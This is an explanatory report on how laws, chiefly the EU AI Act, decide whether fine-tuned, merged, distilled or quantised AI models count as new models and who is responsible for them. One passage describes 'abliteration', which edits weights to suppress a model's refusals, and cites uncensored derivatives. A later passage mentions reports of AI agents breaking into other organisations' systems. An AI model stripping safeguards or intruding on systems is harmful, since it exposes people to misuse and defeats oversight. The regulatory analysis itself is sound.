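# Capability triggers for fine-tuned, merged and otherwise modified AI models

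## How models are modified and how laws decide which ones they cover

A capability trigger is a legal rule that imposes obligations once tests show that an AI model can do certain things, or do them to a certain level. The main alternative is a compute trigger, which imposes obligations once the computation used in training passes a set amount. Both are simplest to apply when one company trains a model and releases it unchanged, but most models are soon modified. Their makers update them, and other companies, researchers and hobbyists retrain them, shrink them, combine them or remove their safety training. The modified model may be able to do things the original could not, and it is often unclear whether the law treats it as a new model and who is legally responsible for it.

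### What a modification changes

A language model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. A program takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights in a series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next token. In pre-training, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them over trillions of tokens until the model predicts the next token well. Anyone who changes or combines weights after pre-training produces a derivative, and the model they started from is its base model.

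Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on much less data. In the most familiar version, a developer collects a few thousand questions with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a great deal of memory when the model is large. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheap way round this. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, the adapter. Take one block of weights, a matrix W with d rows and k columns, which turns an input x into Wx. LoRA adds two thin matrices, B (d rows by r columns) and A (r rows by k columns), and computes

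h = Wx + BAx

where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B together hold 131,072, or less than 1% of that.

Rank 16 is a realistic choice because it was the median in a November 2026 census of 7,051 public adapters for seven popular base models, which Kliukovkin (2026) reports in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* The median adapter file for a base model with 8 billion parameters took up 160 MiB, while the base model itself needs about 16 GB at the usual precision. The owner of an adapter can keep it as a separate file and run it beside the base model, or add BA into W and publish the sum as a complete model. Apart from rounding, both versions behave the same. A law whose only test was whether the original weight file had changed would therefore treat two equivalent models differently.

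Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of the example answers used in ordinary fine-tuning. The model makes many attempts at a task, people or an automatic checker grade them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher" model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats both as forms of fine-tuning. The teacher's weights never enter the student, so the student is a derivative of whichever model supplied its starting weights, even if nearly everything new in it came from the teacher.

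Merging needs little or no training. In the simplest case, someone takes two derivatives of the same base model, with weights W₁ and W₂, picks a number α between 0 and 1, and computes αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for every weight. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that people can do this on consumer hardware and that the work may involve little more than choosing the coefficients. It also reports that merges make up roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, which runs the best-known repository of open models.

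Other changes remove something from a model. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, so a 16 GB model might shrink to 4 GB and run on a laptop. Unlearning is an attempt to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect all of these to make a model somewhat worse in general. They also note that adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one. Anyone setting a threshold therefore has to account for the fact that the same effort can produce very different amounts of change, depending on whether it adds or removes a skill.

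Many techniques improve results without changing the model. A user can write a better prompt or include worked examples in it. A company can wrap the model in software that lets it search the web and run code, or that sends the same problem to several copies at once. It can also change the sampling method, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text, for instance by drawing twenty answers and keeping the best. Because none of this alters the weights, Pacchiardi and colleagues count it as a change to the surrounding AI system, not to the model. They treat chatbots that remember facts about a user the same way, since the memory only alters the model's input.

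This line depends on where a change is made, regardless of its size. A good set of tools may add more to what a model can do than a week of fine-tuning, but a law about models would still count only the fine-tuning. Some methods are also hard to place on either side of the line. In prefix tuning, a developer trains numerical vectors and inserts them at certain layers of the model without changing any of the original weights, yet Pacchiardi and colleagues list it as a fine-tuning method.

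### Counting the computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers). For the most common kind of language model a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting what happens to each weight for each token. Producing a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, which makes 2. Working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes 4 more. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

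6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its weights for any one token, P counts only the weights used for each token. LoRA training takes roughly 4 operations per weight and token, because it doesn't compute corrections to the frozen weights. The formula fits reinforcement learning less well, because generating the attempts also takes computation.

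Fully fine-tuning this model on another 100 million tokens would take 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP according to the formula, or 1/150,000 of the compute used in pre-training. Merging two models of this size takes even less, about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP at three operations per weight, which an ordinary computer can do almost instantly.

Lawmakers can count cumulative training compute, which is the total over all the steps meant to raise a model's capabilities, including earlier training of the weights it starts from. The fine-tuned model's total is then 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP plus a negligible amount for the fine-tuning. If the base model was over a threshold, every such derivative is over it too, even a hobbyist's weekend project. Lawmakers can instead count only the compute used for the modification, but then hardly any derivative will ever reach a threshold designed for pre-training. The EU's guidance compares the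 modifier's compute with one third of the original model's. For merged models, lawmakers also have to decide whether to add up the compute behind each parent.

### Compute triggers and capability triggers

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, allows both kinds of trigger. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers of the most advanced ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have extra safety duties. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that put it in this group if its total training compute is large enough. Other criteria, in Article 51(1) and an annex, allow for evidence such as results on capability tests.

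The case for compute is mostly practical. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins from the planned size of the model and dataset, and nobody has to agree on which tests to run or what counts as a dangerous score. But regulators want to know what a model can do, and compute is only a loose proxy for that when a model is modified. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that some fine-tuning methods get the same result with far less computation than others. A compute figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method. In their view, only experiments on each modification method can establish how well compute, data or cost predicts a change in behaviour.

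A capability trigger depends directly on what the altered model can do, which is what matters, but this is hard to establish. Someone has to test the altered model thoroughly and compare it with the original to find out what the alteration did, which is slower and more expensive than adding up training runs. Someone also has to decide how much change is enough to activate the trigger, which Pacchiardi and colleagues regard as a policy question with no technically right answer. The result also depends on the testers' skill, because they may fail to draw out an ability that a determined user would find.

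Compute triggers and capability triggers can both miss one popular kind of derivative, a model altered to refuse fewer requests. One method, "abliteration", involves finding the internal pattern associated with refusals and editing the weights to suppress it, which takes almost no training. In late October 2026, the trending entries on Hugging Face's *Models* page included an abliterated version of the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with about 27,000 downloads, and an "uncensored", quantised version of Qwen-Image-2.1, an image generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 2.18 million. A compute trigger that counted only the compute used for the modification would almost certainly miss both models. A capability trigger could also miss them if testers measured only performance on hard problems, because the edit mainly affects which requests the model answers. To detect the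 change, testers would have to compare how the original and altered models respond to harmful requests.

### Coverage and responsibility

A trigger determines whether a law applies to a modified model (coverage), but not who must then write the documentation, run the safety tests and report accidents (responsibility). Responsibility could fall on the original provider, which developed the base model and put it on the market, or on the downstream modifier, another party that changes the model without acting for the provider. Even when a law is clear about coverage, two companies may each believe that the other has to comply.

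When a company updates its own model, it is clearly the responsible party, and the only question is whether the law covers the updated model. If an outsider modifies the model, it is also unclear who is responsible. Recital 109 of the AI Act (recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation) offers one way to separate the two questions. Under this recital, the obligations of someone who modifies a general-purpose model should be limited to the modification, for example to adding information about new training data to the existing technical documentation. The modified model is covered, but the modifier does not become responsible for all of its documentation.

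Whether such a division works in practice depends a good deal on who holds the weights. Some providers keep them on their own servers and let customers fine-tune a model through an API (a programming interface). The provider runs the training job and stores the result, so it can inspect the altered model, test it and switch it off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and change them, and the original provider gets no notice. If it later finds a serious problem, it can delete the model from the repository, but copies that others have already downloaded will keep working. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that runs on a laptop and keeps fine-tuning itself on its owner's habits. Nobody publishes the changed model, and it exists only on that laptop.

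Before release, a provider could try to set bounds on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change its model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss this approach, but they know of no technique that does it and doubt that one will arrive soon. A provider can still fine-tune its own model the way an attacker might, but this tests only the changes it thought to try. Unlike the provider, a downstream modifier can test the finished derivative. However, it may not know how much compute went into the base model or what data the original provider used, and it often has no money for serious safety testing.

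By 1 December 2026 developers had built more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's autumn figures by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer report, which put the number at 151,448 and growing by 180 to 210 a day. Of the 134,553 Qwen derivatives in a slightly older table on Hugging Face, *hf derivatives monthly*, 70% are adapters, 21% fine-tuned models and 7% quantised copies. The table shows no merged models for Qwen or anyone else, which cannot be right and probably means that merges are counted in another column.

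Most of these derivatives hardly matter to a regulator because few people use them. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), reports from the same summer survey that 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. A law could reach nearly all use by covering a small minority of models, though a dangerous derivative could do harm with only one user. Not all modifiers are hobbyists. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were Chinese models that someone had fine-tuned, quantised, converted or adapted to particular chips. In those cases the original provider is in a different country from the modifier, and perhaps from the regulator.

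Developers also modify models that are themselves derivatives. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-fine-tune versions of other people's models, is the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google in figures that Constellation Research quotes. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, become shorter and rely more on automatic text with each generation. Licences also tend to become less restrictive, often in breach of an earlier model's licence. Someone who fine-tunes a quantised copy of a merged model may have no reliable record of what went into it, and so no sound way to add up its compute.

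## The EU's one-third-of-compute rule for companies that modify a model

Under recital 97 of the AI Act, modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose model can create a new model. The Act does not set out when the company that made the change becomes the new model's provider. This matters because the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply only to providers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of such an effect is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

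The European Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission alone enforces these duties, through its AI Office, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

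The one-third test applies only to general-purpose models supplied in the EU. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The example model with 8 billion parameters counts as general-purpose, since its 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute is about seven times the threshold.

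Supplying a model includes giving it away, uploading it to a public repository or offering it through an API, as long as this is part of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model and keeps the result private is therefore not a provider, no matter how long the training took. A company that uses its modified model only in-house may be a provider if the model is essential to a service it sells or affects the rights of people in the EU.

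The next question is how much the model has changed. The Commission does not want every fine-tuned model to count as new. It cites the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which an important overhaul of a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson says that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that those making only small changes should not have to meet all the obligations.

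The Commission calls the one-third figure an "indicative criterion", but its explanations of what this means don't quite agree. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model, and compute is evidence of such a change. On that reading, the Commission could still treat someone as a provider if they transformed a model using little compute, although it gives no example. In a separate FAQ about the guidelines, the Commission presents the figure as if it were the whole rule, writing that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

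In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, the compliance professionals Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) regard a significant change in the model as the overriding test, which fits the wording of the guidelines better. They also note that the one-third figure can miss modifications that take little compute but change a model's behaviour and risks a lot. They say a company can either document every adaptation as if the duties applied, or assume that the duties apply only after a clear change in the model or above the compute threshold. The second approach is less work, but the company may need strong arguments if the AI Office challenges it.

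The Commission's reasons for the threshold correspond to the duties it triggers. A modification this large will probably change the model's properties, and regulators and companies building on the model need to know about those changes. The modifier will probably also have used a large amount of data, which makes copyright relevant. If the base was a model with systemic risk, the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk, so its safety assessment does not cover the modified model.

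If the original provider is excused only for changes it couldn't foresee, the Commission apparently expects it to foresee smaller ones. A company that releases the weights of a model with systemic risk would then have to consider in advance what happens when others fine-tune it or remove its refusals. The Commission does not state this explicitly in the guidelines.

The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed amount because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. This is easy to see with the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D. If the modifier updates all P parameters, they cancel out:

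C(modification) / C(original) = (6 × P × D₂) / (6 × P × D₁) = D₂ / D₁

where D₁ is the number of tokens in the original training and D₂ the number in the modification. The rule then comes down to whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. Large and small models get equal treatment, as the Commission intended, but only if their developers used the same amount of data. Suppose two companies each continue training a model on 500 billion tokens. If one model had originally seen 1 trillion tokens, the modification takes half the original compute and the company becomes a provider. If the other had seen 15 trillion, the modification takes about 3%, and that company does not. The same data may well change a heavily trained model less, but the Commission does not make this argument.

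### Changes by the original provider

The one-third rule does not apply to a company that changes its own model. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run and to include anything the provider later does to the model or has others do on its behalf. The law firm Orrick reads the text the same way in its *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which says the compute threshold applies only to downstream actors. A provider could therefore use as much compute for reinforcement learning as it did for pre-training and sell the result under a new name, and it would still legally be the same model.

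In the general FAQ of its AI Act Service Desk, a help point for companies, the European Commission defends treating everything from one pre-training run as one model. It says that developers constantly make small changes, and sometimes large ones, to models already on sale, and that it is hard to say which changes should count. This approach at least gives providers certainty.

The law still applies to an updated model. The provider must keep the model's documentation current and, if the model has systemic risk, continuously assess and reduce the risks, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. The provider must also keep a running total of the compute and notify the Commission if it passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

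The rule may give a company that modifies an old model an earlier deadline than the model's original provider. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission confirms in the FAQ that this later deadline may cover a model released today if it comes from an old enough pre-training run. Another company that made an equally large change to the same old model would probably have to comply at once, because its modified model would be new to the market. Endal and colleagues find it unclear how that company could meet its duties when the original provider may not have to comply until 2027.

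When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it is harder to determine who made the modification. In a footnote to the guidelines, the European Commission says this depends on the individual case and that control over the weights may be an important factor. That points to the original model's provider, in which case the fine-tuned version would be part of the original model's lifecycle and the customer would not be the provider of any model. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary of an AI Office FAQ, similarly describes the obligations as depending on the degree of modification and on who has operational control. A customer with a contractual right to take the fine-tuned weights might be treated differently.

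### Counting the modifier's compute

The threshold is one third of 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2.4 × 10²³. That is 50,000 times the compute needed to fully fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A modifier would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, or 7.5 trillion with LoRA, which uses less compute per token. Unsurprisingly, the European Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion in 2025 and called it "primarily forward-looking".

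Many developers do not publish how much compute they used. A modifier can estimate the figure from the number of parameters and training tokens, if it knows them, or by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it either, the threshold is instead fixed at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other. These are about a third of 10²⁵ and 10²³ FLOP, so in effect the Commission assumes that the base model only just qualified for its category. Often it will have qualified by a wide margin.

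| Training compute of the base model (FLOP) | True third | Fallback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 × 10²³ (the 8-billion-parameter example) | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | 7 times lower |
| 9 × 10²⁴ (just below the systemic-risk line) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² | 90 times lower |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (well above the systemic-risk line) | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 50 times lower |

Suppose a company continues training the 8-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. This is below one third of the original model's actual training compute but above the fallback threshold, so the company becomes a provider only if the original developer has not published its compute figures. The rule therefore gives modifiers a reason to prefer well-documented base models, which may be a good thing, but this difference in treatment is unrelated to the modified model's capabilities.

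The fallback can also be too lenient. If the Commission designated a model trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP as having systemic risk, one-third of its training compute would be 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, but the fallback threshold would be ten times higher.

For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. Developers must use cumulative training compute if a model has systemic risk or if they are determining whether it does. If they merge several models, they must include the compute used to build each one. They can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade answers in reinforcement learning.

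The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data produced by a model, counts towards the cumulative figure unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may not be able to distinguish it from other public data. It does not mention the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, which resemble private synthetic data.

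The rule is lenient on distillation. A developer who distils privately has to count the compute used to generate the training text, but not the compute used to train the teacher model. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters generates 1 billion tokens. At 2 operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on the text takes another 4.8 × 10¹⁹. Even if the developer keeps only a tenth of the generated text, so that the teacher has to generate ten times as much, the total is only about 2 × 10²¹, around 1% of the true one-third threshold. Training the teacher may have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, and much of what the student learns comes from that training, but none of that compute counts. The Commission doesn't explain why it is excluded.

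### What the modifier must do

If a modification makes someone a provider and the base model had no systemic risk, recital 109 limits the new provider's duties. Under Article 53, the modifier must write technical documentation for the authorities and a separate set for companies that build the model into their own products. According to the European Commission, both sets need to describe only the modification. The modifier also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, but these need to cover only the data it used for the modification. A modifier based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU under Article 54.

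A modifier can avoid some of this by publishing the model as open source. It then does not have to write either set of documentation or appoint a representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the data summary, because releasing a model's weights does not reveal what data went into them. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model, and the weights must be public, along with information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply if the modifier charges for access, or if the licence bans commercial use or requires a special licence above a certain number of users. The base model's licence may impose terms like these, in which case the modifier cannot use the exemption even if it wants to give its own work away.

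The duties are much heavier if the base was a model with systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier takes on all the duties of Articles 52 and 55. It must notify the Commission within two weeks and include an estimate of the compute. It must also test the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. No open-source exemption applies.

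Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification, but in its guidelines the Commission applies that limit only to the Article 53 duties. The modifier apparently has to assess the whole model for systemic risk, including the parts that another company built and may have documented badly. The Commission states in its FAQ that a significant modification brings only a duty to document the modification, but it can hardly mean this to cover models with systemic risk.

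A modifier can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. For example, it could argue that it trained a large model so heavily for one narrow task that the model lost most of its other abilities. The modifier must prove its case, and the duties apply while the Commission considers it. The Commission will not accept safety measures as a reason, because it considers that a model with good safeguards still has systemic risk. Safeguards count only as a way of meeting the duties.

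### The stricter draft of April 2025

Three months earlier, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) had proposed lower thresholds. A modifier that used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP would have taken on the ordinary duties, whatever the size of the base model. That threshold was a third of 10²² FLOP, the line for general-purpose models at the time, which the Commission later raised to 10²³. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the proposed threshold equals about 70 billion tokens of full fine-tuning, compared with 5 trillion under the final rule.

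Before the final rule, the threshold for the extra duties was a fixed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the base model had systemic risk. The final rule is much more lenient for the largest models. If a model was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the one-third threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company could therefore use 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without reaching the threshold, whereas a company that trained its own model with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP would fall under the systemic-risk rules.

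The draft was also stricter with original providers. If a company used enough compute to change its own model, the result could have counted as a legally distinct model. The compute thresholds were roughly the same as for outsiders. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that only the final version treated a provider's own modifications as part of a single model lifecycle.

The draft was clearer about duties. The AI Office wrote that a modifier that became the provider of a model with systemic risk would have to carry out the risk assessment "anew for the modified model", and that its obligations would not be limited to the modification. The Commission left this sentence out of the final text and did not replace it.

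The AI Office also assumed in April 2025, without offering evidence, that no downstream modification had yet significantly changed systemic risk. Most modifications are probably harmless, but removing a strong model's refusals could plausibly make it more dangerous.

### A highly capable derivative of a smaller model

The rules are weakest when the base model has no systemic risk and a modification that uses little compute makes it very capable. Suppose a model was trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. Its provider has not had to assess any systemic risks. Another company then uses 10²³ FLOP to distil a much stronger model into it, and publishes a derivative that performs about as well as the world's best models. The modification took 2% of the original compute, far below one third.

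The combined compute of the original model and the modification is 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the 10²⁵ threshold in Article 51(2), so it does not bring the derivative under the systemic-risk rules. To reach the threshold, the modifier would have to use about as much compute as the original developer did.

A total above 10²⁵ FLOP might not be enough either. If a base model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and a modification takes another 1.5 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the Act presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities. But the modification took only a sixth of the original compute, so the modifier is not a provider under the one-third criterion. The original provider did not make or release this version, so it is unclear who should notify the Commission.

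This gap exists only for base models between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. For a smaller base model, a modification big enough to bring the total to 10²⁵ always uses more than a third of the original compute. Under the AI Office's April draft, a modifier who knew the base model's compute, or could reasonably be expected to know it, would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk once the combined compute passed 10²⁵. The AI Office's reason was that nobody would have assessed the systemic risks of such a model before. That is still true, but the final guidelines don't include the rule.

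Article 51(1)(a) looks more promising because it is a capability trigger. It covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". It sets no minimum amount of compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is classified as having systemic risk from the moment it meets this condition. On a literal reading, the derivative would qualify on the day its developer finished training it.

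In practice, the Commission does not expect providers to act on this. The Act requires the Commission to judge capabilities with suitable tools, such as benchmarks, but leaves the details to further legislation, which the Commission had not adopted when it issued the guidelines. Until it does, only compute triggers the duty to notify. In its Service Desk FAQ, the Commission goes further, saying that providers of models below 10²⁵ FLOP need not notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated their model. This in effect suspends the Act's capability trigger for models below that threshold, though the Commission may have had little choice, since few small companies could prove that their model does not match the leading ones.

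The standard for high-impact capabilities also rises over time, because it depends on the most advanced models of the day and the Commission does not tie it to a fixed level. A derivative that can help someone attack a power grid would not qualify on that ground alone if the leading models were much more capable overall.

The remaining route is designation under Article 51(1)(b), which lets the Commission decide that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include how autonomously a model can act and which tools it can use. Only designation could clearly cover the example derivative, because it can apply to models below the compute threshold and takes capabilities into account.

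It is slow, though, because the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and by then people may have been downloading the derivative for months. Since the modification took only 2% of the original compute, the Commission would also first have to conclude that the modifier became a provider because the capabilities changed significantly. The guidelines leave room for this conclusion, but the modifier could reply that the Commission's own FAQ ties provider status to one third of the compute. No court has yet decided which reading is correct.

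### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

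The one-third rule appears not to have changed. In May 2026 the European Commission's page still gave 18 July 2025 as the guidelines' publication date and showed no revision. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to both 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026, which would suggest a new version. But the content it describes matches the 2025 text, so 18 July 2026 is most likely a mistake for 18 July 2025. The Commission repeats the one-third criterion and both fallbacks in its 2026 FAQ and adds that its approach may change as modifiers use more compute.

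The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports dozens of recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the recipients.

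The only recipients named in press reports are original providers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, describes requests to these two companies after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had already warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". None of these reports names a company that the Commission has treated as a provider because it modified someone else's model. One of the dozens of unnamed recipients could be such a company, but the threshold is so high that there may be few candidates.

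The AI Office is unlikely to find many modified models by searching. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Qwen models alone have more than 170,000 derivatives. A modifier who stays below one third of the compute does not have to tell the office anything. The office will therefore depend heavily on outside tips. According to Mätzler, it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models.

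## Changes to high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for changes to AI systems and changes to models, and companies often confuse them. A system is a product built around one or more models, with prompts, filters, a user interface and links to other software. A change to a high-risk system can be a "substantial modification" however little computing power it takes, because the test is whether the change affects the system's intended purpose or its compliance with the Act.

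A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which cover eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as certain medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and robust enough. Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets these requirements. These duties do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed the first of them to December 2027.

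### What counts as a substantial modification

Under the definition in point 23 of *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a substantial modification can happen only after the system is on the EU market or in use. Anything a developer does before then is ordinary development. Live testing is harder to classify, because a provider that sends some users to a new version to see how it performs could be either researching that version or releasing a modified system.

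The change must also be one that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. That assessment is therefore the baseline for every later change, and the provider has some choice over how much it covers. Daniel Schnurr discusses this choice in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. A provider that plans for many changes from the start will have to repeat the assessment less often, but it presumably has more to test and document before launch.

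Finally, the change must affect either the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or its intended purpose. Retraining might affect compliance by making a system less accurate for older people. Read literally, "affect" includes improvements. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page is broader still, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation.

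CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification unless the vendor's assessment anticipated them all. It is less clear whether smaller changes would count, such as using the system for all the retailer's vacancies, retraining it on the past year's applications, or lowering the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings menu. Lowering the cut-off may affect who gets an interview, even though it leaves the code and weights unchanged.

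### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the organisation already using the system will use the modified version. The Commission's Blue Guide does not require repeat tests on aspects of a product that the modification does not affect.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after their release. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A recruitment system could therefore adjust to recruiters' feedback every week, as long as it stayed within the limits its provider had set. Without this exception, the provider might need a new assessment every week.

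Even a planned change to one AI system can cause problems in others that use its output. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and passes the score to other vendors' systems, including one that suggests doses of anaesthetic and one that warns staff if a patient gets worse after the operation. The first vendor then retrains its model on newer patients, as planned, and its scores become more accurate for elderly people. But the other vendors tested their systems with the old scores, so the warnings may become less reliable. Nobody has substantially modified any single system, but together the systems may now be more dangerous.

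### How a modifier becomes the provider

Article 25(1), in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, sets out when a distributor, importer, deployer (an organisation that uses a system professionally) or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use. No technical change is necessary, and the companies involved can divide the obligations differently by contract.
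- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system is still high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. This includes general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots.

The first provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. CERRE had complained in June that the extent of this help was unclear, and the new list partly resolves that. The same amendments allow fines for companies that do not cooperate.

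A provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This opt-out makes sense for a chatbot, but it is probably useless for a system that was high-risk from the start, since nobody can change it into one.

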